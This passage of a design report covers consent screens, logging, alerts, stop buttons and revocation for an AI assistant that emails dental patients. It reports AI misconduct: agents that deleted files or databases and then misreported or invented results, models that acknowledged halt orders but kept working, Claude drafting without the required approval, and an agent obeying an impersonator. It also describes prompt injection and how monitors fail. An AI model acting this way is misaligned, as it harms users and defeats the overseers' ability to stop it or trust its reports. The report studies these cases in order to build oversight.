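Fricke, Garau and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment*, surveyed 1,446 people across Europe, mostly cancer patients. About 70% felt they had received enough information about their treatment options, but about a quarter both felt adequately informed and said their oncologist had never discussed combining treatments. This suggests that people can feel informed about their options without having heard of one of them, though some of these respondents may not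 have needed a combination.

The same survey found that 195 people could name a benefit of combined treatment but no harm, while only 55 could name a harm but no benefit. The practice should therefore require its testers to name one thing that could go wrong.

Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, gave 275 adults in Romania a consent text for an imaginary medical procedure. They compared how well people thought they had understood it with their scores on eight multiple-choice questions. People who thought they had understood tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. People willing to sign scored no higher than the others, so willingness to sign was not evidence of understanding.

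*Informed consent*, a 2009 review, found that participants in clinical research were satisfied with the amount of information they received in 12 of the 15 studies that measured satisfaction, but adequately understood their right to withdraw in only 7 of 16 studies. An operator could easily be satisfied with an approval screen without knowing how to stop the assistant.

#### Asking people to explain it back

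Doctors have a better check, called teach-back, in which patients explain in their own words what they heard. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) describes it as a cycle in which the doctor explains, asks the patient to repeat the main points, corrects any mistakes and asks again. The doctor begins with a sentence like "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that patients don't feel they are taking an exam. For the practice's test, the team could say, "We want to find out whether this screen explains things properly."

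People who intend to use teach-back, which means asking someone to explain information in their own words, often don't. Seely and colleagues cite a study in which trainee doctors thought they used it 60% of the time but did so only 2.5% of the time. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, most research staff said they checked understanding by asking whether participants had any questions. That check is weak because people who have missed something important may not know what to ask. The team should write its questions down and ask every tester all of them.

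Teach-back finds misunderstandings better than it corrects them. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) randomly assigned 575 surgical patients to computer-based consent with or without a repeat-back step. Average comprehension was 71.4% with the step and 68.2% without it, and the step added 2.6 minutes. A quiz at the end is therefore unlikely to make up for a confusing screen. But if a tester reads the "any address" version and then says "it can only email our patients," the team knows which line to rewrite.

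### How many testers are enough

Five or six people are often enough to reveal a badly worded line, but comparing two screens takes more. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected unsafe approval rates, the number of independent decisions needed for each screen is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the screens are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

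| Purpose | Independent decisions per screen |
|---|---|
| Tell 55% from 24% | About 36 |
| Tell 32.5% from 24.2% | About 460 |

Hossain and colleagues had 120 harmful decisions per screen, which was enough to detect the difference between the Ledger and the plainest screen but far too few to detect the smaller difference between the Ledger and the full log. A small team should therefore test big changes, such as adding the missing facts, and settle minor questions of wording by listening to testers.

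Two decisions by the same person aren't independent, because a careless tester is likely to approve both harmful requests. If each person makes *m* such decisions, the team has to multiply *n* by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ* runs from 0, if a person's decisions are unrelated, to 1, if they are always the same. With two decisions each and an assumed *ρ* of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.3. The 36 decisions become 47, or 24 people per screen, and the 460 become 598, or 299 people.

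Even if 60 people each see one harmful request and nobody approves it, the true unsafe approval rate could be close to 5%. At that rate, the chance that all 60 would refuse is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. If a thousand offices each received one such request, a 5% rate would mean about 50 unsafe approvals. Ruling out a rate above 1% in the same way takes about 300 people.

### Testing again when the screen is familiar

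First-day results overstate how carefully people will read later. Anthropic's testers, for instance, caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. *Safety Nudges* calls for longer trials to see whether attention lasts once a tool is no longer new.

Attention probably fades faster when people see the question more often. After Chrome adopted Felt and colleagues' design, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later. Most users saw at most one such warning a month. A request for a new capability is similarly rare, while the manager may see several email drafts a day.

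The team should therefore run a second session for the draft-approval screen, in which a harmful request appears only after at least 50 ordinary ones. For the capability screen, the team can contact the same testers six to eight weeks later and repeat the questions without showing the screen again. *How well does informed consent work for spinal deformity surgery patients?*, in Becker's Spine Review, reports that patients' recall of surgical risks had fallen to 18% after six to eight weeks. If testers forget as much, the manager will need a place to look up what she allowed.

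*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people about real warnings they had just seen. Their reasons for obeying or ignoring the warnings varied widely with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation explained them. Once testers have finished all 24 requests, they should therefore explain why they approved each harmful one.

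### Treating testers fairly

Before the session, the team should tell testers that the assistant is simulated, what the team will record, and that they can stop at any time. The team can keep the planted requests secret until the end, as Anthropic did with the behavior it was measuring. It should then explain them and let testers withdraw their answers.

A receptionist who has just approved a harmful request may feel foolish or worry that her employer will find out. The team should tell her that it treats the mistake as a flaw in the screen, and shouldn't share individual results with employers. It should also pay her for the full session, however she answers.

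The planted requests must not be able to do harm. The practice, patients and email addresses are fictional, and the buttons only record an answer. Yan's simulation likewise had no access to real accounts.

Trying a new screen on real customers needs more care. Felt and colleagues tested only warnings they expected to help, monitored the results closely and would have stopped the experiment if any version had made people less safe.

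### A pass mark and signs of failure

None of these studies sets a pass mark for an approval screen, so the following are proposals:

| Measure | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 10% or lower |
| Legitimate approval rate | 85% or higher |
| Correct predictions | At least 85% on every question |
| Stopping the assistant | 90% of testers succeed within a minute |
| Median time on the capability screen | At least 15 seconds |
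| Confident mistakes | At most 5% of predictions are wrong and at least 90% sure |

The pass mark for predictions applies to each question separately because an average can hide a serious gap. In the study by Tănase and colleagues, participants answered 85% of questions correctly overall but only 65% on the hardest.

The first mark is hard to meet. People approved about a quarter of harmful requests even with the Ledger, and the participants in Yan's study who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching actions. A small test also can't prove that a screen has met the mark. If 3 of 36 testers approve the "any address" request, the measured rate is 8.3%, but the true rate could be about 20%.

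When a screen fails, the pattern of results can suggest why. These causes are also proposals, though the browser research supports the third:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Both approval rates are high | The screen looks routine, or testers want to finish | Put the unusual fact first and ask less often |
| Both approval rates are low | The warning is frightening but vague | Name the specific harm and the limits |
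| Few unsafe approvals, but poor predictions | The layout steers people towards refusing | Make the buttons equal and rewrite the text |
| Good predictions, but many unsafe approvals | Refusing costs too much, or the brief is ambiguous | Offer another way to do the job, or fix the brief |
| Testers think it can do more than it can | A heading is too broad | Describe the particular request in the heading |
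| Testers can name a benefit but no harm | The worst result is too vague or too far down | Move it up and make it concrete |
| Many confident mistakes | A familiar word means something different here | Replace the word that testers repeat when they explain the screen |
| More unsafe approvals late in the session | Habituation or tiredness | Cut the number of questions |

If two rounds of rewriting don't lower the unsafe approval rate, the provider should stop revising the text and narrow the request with an enforced limit.

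## Watching what the agent does with its new access

Suppose the approval screen has passed its tests and the manager has agreed to the narrower request. The assistant now sends standard reminders to confirmed patients without asking her, but any other email needs her approval. She agreed based on what she expected the assistant to do, and the practice can now compare that with what it does.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that supervising an agent less closely doesn't remove the work of checking, but moves it. Someone still has to set limits beforehand, the software has to keep evidence during the work, and someone has to check the result and repair mistakes afterwards. A small practice has little time for this, so the provider should plan it for them:

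| Stage | What the software records | Who sees it | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, first four weeks | Every email, and whether it matches the calendar | The manager, daily | One wrong recipient or time pauses sending |
| Weekly digest, from the first week | Totals for each consequence category, and anything unusual | The manager | A change she can't explain |
| Alerts, at any time | The suspicious action and the steps before it | A trained reviewer at the provider, then the manager if needed | Software holds the message until someone decides |
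| Review, every three months | Totals compared with the first month, and unused access | The manager, with her IT consultant if she has one | Growth nobody intended, or access nobody uses |

These periods and triggers are proposals. A capability that could do more damage, such as issuing refunds, deserves a longer trial.

### The trial period

During the trial, the provider's software could limit the assistant to 20 reminders a day, sent only while the front desk is open, so that someone is there to stop the assistant and phone the patients if something goes wrong. The assistant should work with the real inbox and calendar, because the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox.

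A trial with no errors rules out frequent mistakes but not rare ones. At about 10 reminders a day, the assistant would send 200 in four weeks. Even if all 200 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%, by the same calculation as for the screen's testers (0.985²⁰⁰ is about 5%). The practice should therefore loosen one limit at a time and keep the others. The manager should make each change herself, because limits that expire automatically could give the assistant more freedom when nobody is paying attention.

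### Why the agent shouldn't write the record

An agent's summary of its own week would be least reliable when something had gone wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the report made the agent's reaction clear, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognized the harm and apologized, and 11% misreported events, for example by inventing test results. One agent erased a file and immediately afterward announced that no problems had occurred.

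Where the reports showed whether anyone could recover the files, 40% of cases were unrecoverable. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

People post about dramatic failures more than dull ones, so these percentages don't show how agents usually behave. Most users (83%) noticed the harm immediately, but that figure is probably too high for other settings. People seldom report problems they never notice. A programmer soon notices a deleted file, but a dental manager might not hear about a misdirected email unless a patient complained.

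The record should therefore come from the software that runs the tools. That software handles every call the model makes, so it can record the recipient and time without relying on the model's account. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) adds that the decision permitting an action should be saved before the action runs. Many systems write their log alongside the action, so a crash or a planted instruction can leave the log incomplete or wrong when someone needs it. The Janus system can hold an action back until that decision is saved.

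The software should also save the result afterwards. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogs the design decisions in the software around a model. It says that if a crash occurs between the two entries, the record should show the outcome as unknown and advise checking before trying again. Otherwise, a patient could get the same reminder twice or not at all.

For each email, the practice's record would include:

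- the time, recipient and template
- what prompted the email, such as a calendar entry or a patient's message
- the rule that allowed it, or the person who approved it
- whether the details matched the calendar
- whether the mail service accepted it

The practice's Sent folder is a second record, and the assistant can't delete anything from it. If the folder contains 61 of the assistant's emails and the log lists 58, someone should find out why.

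An accurate record of an action can still contain the model's mistake. Arslan tested Janus on loan applications, where it checked the amount the model declared. If an applicant asked for 40,000 and the model extracted 4,000, Janus would check 4,000. In two sets of stress tests, Janus paid four and three loans, respectively, whose declared amounts were lower than the applicants had requested. This is why the practice needs to compare its log with the calendar.

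### Holding changes until someone accepts them

Some mistakes do no damage if the agent's changes stay provisional. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a system that sits between an agent and the computer's files. When the agent edits or deletes something, YoloFS keeps the change in a separate area and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the new version and can keep working, but it can't commit the changes itself. At the end, the user reviews a list of the changes and commits or discards them.

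YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can undo unexpected changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file.

In tests of YoloFS, Claude Code worked on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. One command was a formatting tool that also deleted documents. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 tasks. In the other 3 it accepted the damage as part of the job, but the originals were still safe because nobody had committed the changes. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other.

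YoloFS didn't hinder the agent on 112 routine tasks. The agent completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced how often it needed the user from 0.9 to 0.4 times per task.

No people took part in these tests, so the 3 remaining cases show only that a user could have rejected the damage. In one of them, a script copied a program's files to a new location and deleted the originals. The agent treated this as normal behavior, and a hurried user might have done the same. The test projects also had at most 41 lines of code, so their lists of changes were short.

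The practice could use the same method for calendar changes, if it later allows them. The assistant could rearrange Thursday's appointments in a provisional copy, and the front desk would see "6 appointments moved, 1 removed" before anything changed in the real calendar. The method works less well for email, because a message can't be taken back once it has been sent.

### A digest the manager can use

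Salerno and colleagues found that even software practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see and review, such as results and logs, and are less sure what agents do out of view. A dental manager sees less and has little time to look, so her digest should take about a minute to read and begin with anything she needs to decide.

> **Your assistant's week: January 11–15**
>
> **Please check**
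>
> - **Blocked:** On Wednesday it tried to email an address that isn't on your patient list. It had just read a message from an unknown sender. Nothing went out. [See both messages]
> - **Busier than usual:** It sent 19 reminders on Tuesday. It normally sends about 10 a day. All 19 matched the calendar.
>
> **What it did**
>
> - **Sent:** 61 emails (52 standard reminders and 9 replies that you approved)
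> - **Looked up:** messages or appointments, 139 times
> - **Spent, deleted or changed in the calendar:** nothing. It has no access to do these.
>
> **New this week**
>
> - It emailed 4 patients for the first time. The front desk had confirmed all 4.
> - It drafted its first reply about a bill. You approved it.
>
> **Not used:** It hasn't offered anyone a cancelled slot since December 11. [Turn this off]
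>
> **Records:** Complete for all five days.
>
> [ Pause email ] [ Open 3 emails chosen at random ]

The blocked email did no harm, but it could mean that someone has planted an instruction in the inbox or that the assistant is trying to do something nobody asked for. Ten attempts to reach the same address should appear as one item with a count, so that they don't push everything else off the screen.

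First uses and new recipients are worth listing because past good behavior is little evidence of how the assistant will handle them. It may have sent 500 correct reminders and still mishandle a reply about a bill. Unusual volume can reveal a loop or a misunderstood instruction even when each message looks fine. Listing unused access shows the manager which capabilities she can remove without losing anything she relies on.

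Without the line about records, someone reading the digest could also mistake a logging failure on Thursday for a quiet day. Joshi describes a similar fault, in which a program handles an error internally and stores the job as "completed", so the history shows no problem.

Ordinary software should fill in every line of the digest from the tool record, as on the approval screen. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that a concise result can hide the step that mattered. The manager can open the messages themselves from the digest, and the random sample gives her a reason to do so in weeks when nothing looks wrong.

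### How many alerts would be real

A weekly digest is too slow to report the theft of a patient list, so the provider also needs alerts. The alerts supplement the automated review that runs before an action, because software can sometimes detect a pattern only after several actions.

Suppose the assistant has become busier and takes 500 actions a week, one of them harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones. Those rates sound good, but the expected number of alerts is

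0.90 × 1 + 0.02 × 499 ≈ 0.9 + 10.0 = 10.9

or about 11 a week. Only 0.9 of them is real, which is about 1 in 12. The harmless actions produce most of the alerts because there are so many more of them.

| Situation | Alerts a week | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10.9 | 1 in 12 |
| The detector catches 99% of harmful actions | 11.0 | 1 in 11 |
| The detector raises false alarms on only 0.4% of harmless actions | 2.9 | 1 in 3 |
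| The assistant takes one harmful action every five weeks | 10.2 | 1 in 57 |

Catching more harmful actions hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, whereas cutting false alarms raises it a great deal. The 0.4% false-alarm rate is a plausible target, at least for code, because Anthropic's automated review wrongly blocked that share of ordinary actions in its March evaluation. The last row matches the earlier assumption of ten dangerous requests a year. At that rate, the manager would get more than 50 false alarms for each real one, and would probably dismiss the real one along with them.

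She therefore shouldn't be the first to see the alerts. A trained reviewer at the provider could recognize the common false alarms, having seen them at other offices. This costs money, because a thousand offices would produce nearly 11,000 alerts a week. At two minutes each, that is about 360 hours of work, or nine full-time jobs.

A second automated check could reduce the number of alerts to review. If it forwarded 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, each office would have about 1.8 alerts a week left, nearly half of them real. But the two checks together would catch 81% of harmful actions, down from 90% with one check. The calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both use similar models.

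Until someone reviews an alert, the software should hold the suspicious message and send the others. Pausing all email at every alert would needlessly stop the reminders about ten times a week. Several alerts within a few minutes would justify a full pause.

The reviewer should contact the manager when the manager knows something that would settle the matter, such as whether a patient really asked for a copy of a bill. The reviewer should also report any confirmed leak to her immediately, because she has to decide what to tell her patients.

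### Why better log displays can mislead

Reading an agent's log is slow, and a better display ought to help. Yet the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built, mentioned earlier, mainly made people faster and more confident. The detailed results show why that matters for a digest. The 12 participants worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. Each judged eight of an agent's answers, four with an ordinary log and four with the new display:

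| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the published percentages and averages. With so few participants, the size of the effects on speed and confidence is uncertain.

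The new display included a checklist of what the task required, which may explain some of the extra confidence. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green check mark even if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement. "Matched the calendar" should appear in a digest only when separate software has made the comparison.

An earlier study in the same series compared three kinds of summary. People recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the questions differed between the two. The practice's digest should therefore focus on what reached patients, because a sensible series of steps can still end in the wrong email.

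Participants also wanted to know what the agent had failed to find. In the first study, an agent comparing the cost of aquarium tickets couldn't find the child price and estimated it in six of the twelve attempts. Only three people noticed. If the practice's assistant can't find a patient's appointment, the digest should report that.

### What people do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next time it stops.)

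Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to stepping in when something needs correcting. That is encouraging, but interruptions don't measure how much harm people prevent. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

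The dental manager may not develop the same habit. As Anthropic points out, programmers often sit in front of the agent and can test its code, whereas she is with patients while the assistant works. The stakes also differ. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, about half of them in software engineering, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and emails make up 61 of the 200 actions in the practice's digest.

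Over time, she may well approve more actions automatically, as the programmers did, without interrupting the agent more often. The provider can watch for this. If she hasn't opened a digest for a month, the software could go back to a smaller daily limit on replies and tell her why.

### A stop control that works

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine server check and, after the first or second command, ordered them to halt. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, carried on in all 40 trials. In half of those trials, the order appeared in the conversation itself, and the agents acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of trials.

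Newer models may be more likely to obey a message asking them to stop. But when Munirathinam had the software surrounding the model end the work, the work stopped in all 120 trials across six models. A stop button should also end the work through that software, and should never just send the model a message asking it to stop.

#### What the button has to halt

Even a stop in the surrounding software can leave a command running. Joshi tested this three times by pressing the keys that interrupt a program while Joshi's own agent was running a 30-second command. Each time, the agent immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end.

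Joshi lists several other things that can survive a stop. Applied to the practice, they suggest these tests, all on an invented practice with test addresses:

| What has to halt | How to test it |
|---|---|
| New actions | Press stop halfway through 20 reminders, then count the emails that arrive |
| An action already under way | Press stop during a slow action and check later whether it took effect |
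| Scheduled work | Press stop in the evening and see whether the morning reminders go out |
| Open approval questions | Press stop, then press "Send" on a draft that was already on the screen |
| Other agents that the assistant started | Start one, press stop and look for further actions in the log |
| Work that resumes after a restart | Press stop, restart the software and check that the old task stays stopped |

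Joshi recommends repeating the tests that depend on timing thirty times, because a stop can work on most attempts and fail on one.

#### How fast it has to be

The damage depends on how quickly the assistant acts as well as how quickly it stops. If it sends *r* emails a minute, someone takes *t* minutes to notice a problem, and the button takes *s* minutes to work, the number of wrong emails is about

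*r* × (*t* + *s*)

If a receptionist takes ten minutes to notice that an agent is sending emails it shouldn't, the emails will have reached 600 patients at one a second, but only 10 at one a minute. The provider should aim to block new actions within a second of someone pressing the stop button, but a limit on the sending rate will usually protect more people. An agent deleted the PocketOS database and its backups in nine seconds, too fast for a stop button to have helped.

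#### Who can press it, and where

People may not press a stop button even when it is in front of them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The practice should tell everyone at the front desk that they may pause the assistant without asking, and let them try pausing it once. Only the manager should be able to restart it.

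The button should work only for someone signed in to the practice's account. Perez mentions an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The assistant should treat an emailed order to stop like any other untrusted content.

The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk AI systems, but Perez argues that no single button can be enough for an agent. An agent can be stopped in at least six places, including the model, its connections to tools and the servers that run it, and none is perfect. The manager can't stop an assistant that runs on the provider's computers by closing her laptop. She needs the provider's button and, if that fails, a way to disconnect the assistant through Google.

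*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends interventions of different strengths, from slowing an agent down to shutting it off. The practice could have separate "Pause email" and "Stop everything" controls, so that a receptionist worried about one odd message doesn't have to give up the inbox sorting as well.

The *Consensus* also makes whoever controls the system the agent runs on responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. Nobody can reverse a sent email, but after someone stops the agent, the provider's software can list everyone who received one, with telephone numbers, so the front desk can start calling them.

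### The three-month review

Digests that compare one week with the last will miss gradual change. Perez notes that in realistic tests, agents go wrong more often by drifting through a series of sensible-looking steps than by openly resisting control. The practice's habits can drift too. If the assistant handles 5% more replies each week, no single digest will look odd, but after 13 weeks it will be handling almost 90% more.

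The three-month review should therefore compare the latest month with the first. The manager can ask whether she would approve the current use as a new request. She should also review the limits she has loosened since the trial and any access the assistant hasn't used.

### What the records cost in privacy

A full log would copy much of the practice's most sensitive information to a new place. It could show that a patient asked about a missed payment or a painful infection. A thief who couldn't get into the inbox might get into the log instead. Patients never agreed to this copy and probably don't know about it.

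The log also records which staff member approved each draft, when, and after how many seconds. The practice could use this to judge how hard a receptionist works, and she might then approve drafts faster or avoid pressing the stop button. The practice should tell staff what the log contains and agree not to use it to measure their performance.

Keeping less in the log is the simplest protection, but it makes mistakes harder to investigate. For sent emails, the log can point to the message in the Sent folder instead of storing a second copy. For blocked emails, the log may have the only copy, and the text could be evidence of an attack, so the provider could keep it for 30 days and then delete it unless someone is investigating.

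Reviewers at the provider should first see each alert with names and health details hidden, and reveal those details only if they can't decide without them. The software should record each time a reviewer does this. Some alerts will take longer to resolve, and reviewers will misjudge a few because they didn't see a detail that mattered.

Anthropic made a similar trade-off in its study of how people supervise agents. Privacy constraints prevented its researchers from reading the records, so they had a model classify them and couldn't check most of the classifications by hand. They found that the model sometimes classified records as showing human involvement when there was none. A provider that counts "emails a person reviewed" in the same way should expect the count to be too high.

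## Recording, withdrawing and renewing the grant

Suppose the manager agreed on December 1 to let the assistant email patients whom the front desk has confirmed. By March she may have forgotten the details, the connector may have changed, or someone else may have taken over her job. A written record would let whoever is in charge see what the practice agreed to, and then withdraw or renew the grant.

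### What the record should hold

The provider's software should save the record as soon as the manager answers. It should include:

- the exact screen she saw, as text and as a picture, with the options she didn't choose
- the capability, its limits and what enforces each limit
- the purpose, in her own words if she gave an instruction
- who approved it, in what role and when
- when the permission ends
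- the tools it covered, the model in use and the result of the combination check

An entry such as "email: allowed" would be little help if a patient complained about a leak. The practice would need to know whether the screen had shown "confirmed patients" or "any address", and the provider may have rewritten the screen since.

The draft standard *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes that software turn the operations an agent wants to perform into a structured token that omits the user's original words. This keeps private text out of the token, but nobody could check from the token alone whether the operations matched the request. The practice should therefore record the manager's instruction separately.

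The record should contain as little information about patients as possible. For example, "patients the front desk has confirmed" describes the limit without naming anyone. Arslan's Janus system can encrypt the personal data in a log and later erase someone's data by destroying the key, which leaves the rest of the log intact.

### Tying the approval to what happens next

An approval is useful only if the software then does what the person approved. For certain payments, European rules require the approval code to stop working if the amount or the payee changes after the customer approves.

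Arslan found that this protection can easily fail. Janus had passed all its own checks, but it tied each approval to an attempt at a step, not to the step's details. In a test, an approval for 100 authorized 1,000,000 because the software could change the amount while the approval request was pending. Auditing the log didn't reveal the problem, since each entry was valid by itself. Arslan's first fix could still be bypassed in five ways.

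Janus also left the figures out of the approval questions it sent to checking programs, so the two programs in its sample application approved everything. A person who sees only "Approve this step?" likewise lacks the details needed to judge the request.

For a single email, the provider can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the recipient, text or attachment changes. The software stores the fingerprint of the draft the manager approved, and sends the email only if its fingerprint matches the stored one.

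A lasting grant has no exact message to match, so the software has to check each action against the recorded limits. It should allow an action *a* at time *t* only if

*a* ∈ *L*, *t* < *T*, *R*(*t*) = 0 and *V*(*t*) = *V*₀

Here *L* is the set of actions within the limits, and *T* is the end date. *R* becomes 1 once someone withdraws the grant. *V*₀ is the version of the tools and limits that the manager approved, and *V*(*t*) is the current one. Each email's log entry should include the grant record's number, so that anyone investigating a complaint about the email can find the permission that allowed it.

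The service must also check the permission again at the moment the action takes effect, because someone may have revoked it since the agent last looked (*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, 2026). *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports that in a data-sharing system, revoking an agreement blocked the next action only if the software consulted a separate register of revocations. The researchers had assumed the block would be automatic, but the agreement itself looked the same after it was revoked.

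### Whose consent it is

The manager can authorize the assistant to act for the practice, but she can't consent on behalf of her patients, even by ticking a box marked "I confirm that my patients agree".

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the practice would normally be the controller, which decides why and how to use patients' data. The provider would be a processor, which handles the data on the practice's instructions under a contract. If the provider used patients' emails for its own purposes, it would go beyond that role.

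The practice needs a legal basis for using the data, and a further justification if it is health data. Consent can provide both, but other grounds connected with providing care can too, so the practice doesn't necessarily need each patient's consent to send a reminder. It still has to tell patients how it uses their data and which kinds of companies receive it. If it relies on consent, it must be able to prove that the patient agreed, and it must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it.

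The assistant therefore needs permission from both the manager and the recipient. If Mr. Jones asks the practice to stop emailing him, the software should remove him from the list of permitted recipients, even though the manager's grant runs until March 31.

In the United States, a practice covered by the health privacy law HIPAA generally needs a "business associate agreement" with any company that handles patient information for it. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), organizations on the Enterprise plan can get a HIPAA-ready version of Claude, and since July their administrators have been able to review the agreement and switch on the required settings themselves. A small practice on another plan should settle the question of an agreement before it connects its inbox.

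Providers' terms also affect who is responsible for a mistake. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages it sends and tasks it runs on a schedule. Such terms divide responsibility between the practice and the provider, but they don't reduce the patients' rights.

### The AI Act and Singapore's framework

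The EU's AI Act places its strictest operating duties on high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether someone can repay a loan. These systems must be able to record events automatically. Arslan says this duty begins on December 2, 2027, following an amendment adopted in July 2026, so guides that still give August 2026 are out of date. The duties on human oversight and on deployers, the organizations that use a system, belong to the same group of rules and follow the same timetable.

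The oversight rules require a provider to design a high-risk system so that the people supervising it can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to supervise it. The deployer must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

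An assistant that sends appointment reminders probably isn't high-risk, but one that decides which emergency patients a dentist sees first might be, because the Act's high-risk list includes emergency healthcare triage. A small change of purpose could bring new legal duties, which is one reason to write the purpose into the grant record.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework asks organizations to assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help end users act responsibly. This supports naming one accountable person in the approval record and giving that person training as well as an approval button. Neither the framework nor the AI Act prescribes a form for the record, so the form proposed here is a design choice.

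### How well products let people withdraw access

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting users control an agent's permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of the six, including MiniScope, allow changes only between sessions, so a user couldn't withdraw access during a long job. Two other proposals learn new rules from a user's answers but give the user no way to prevent or reverse this. Some of the researchers may have concentrated on other problems, but a designer who copies their systems would have to add a way to withdraw permission.

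The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried generally did better. In Claude Cowork, however, an old task kept its folder permissions and could use them again if the user reopened it, although new tasks started without them. Michael and Roesner found no lasting way to remove this access except through the computer's operating system or by uninstalling the app.

They also repeated the test in which Claude created a draft without asking, despite the "Needs approval" setting. Claude did this at least three times in June and July 2026, and they reported it to Anthropic on July 2. When they asked why, Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from their request. The review covered only two companies' products and used accounts created for the review.

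Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang's analysis of 18 web agents, presented at the CHI 2026 conference, found similar problems across a wider range of products. As Michael and Roesner summarize it, permissions were too broad, options for revoking them were missing or deceptive, and the choices users made during a conversation didn't always match the access the system had.

#### What has changed since

Anthropic now explains more about when Claude asks. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* lists three modes and four settings for each tool in a connector:

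| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, but a tool marked destructive gets a check or a question first | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs unless an automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

"Needs approval" therefore guarantees an approval request in only one of the three modes, and Auto is becoming the default on most paid plans. The company is gradually introducing "Always ask", which fills the gap that Michael and Roesner found, although some features don't fully support it yet. Choosing "Always allow" later, even on a phone, overrides "Always ask".

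"Always ask" also has a drawback, because the person's answer replaces the automated check for that tool. In Anthropic's own study, that check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so an operator who chooses the strictest-sounding setting and then approves requests without reading them could have less protection. A provider could avoid this by running the automated check first and asking the operator only about actions that pass.

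It is less clear how folder access has changed. Anthropic now says each local file is checked against the user's permissions before a task uses it. Neither help page explains how to disconnect a folder. Users can delete an old task, which should at least prevent anyone from reopening it.

ChatGPT appears to have changed as well. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance in its chat mode, but OpenAI now describes permission settings that allow this. Products change so often that the provider should retest withdrawal before each release.

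### Withdrawing access step by step

In an emergency, the front desk should press the stop button and the manager should then revoke the token, even if work is unfinished. A planned withdrawal should begin with a list of open tasks. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes an imagined rental application in which a security rule blocks an agent partway through. The system works as designed, but the user loses a holding deposit and gets a generic error message. At the practice, the equivalent might be a patient who has been offered a new appointment but has received no confirmation.

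The manager, or the provider on her behalf, can then work through these steps:

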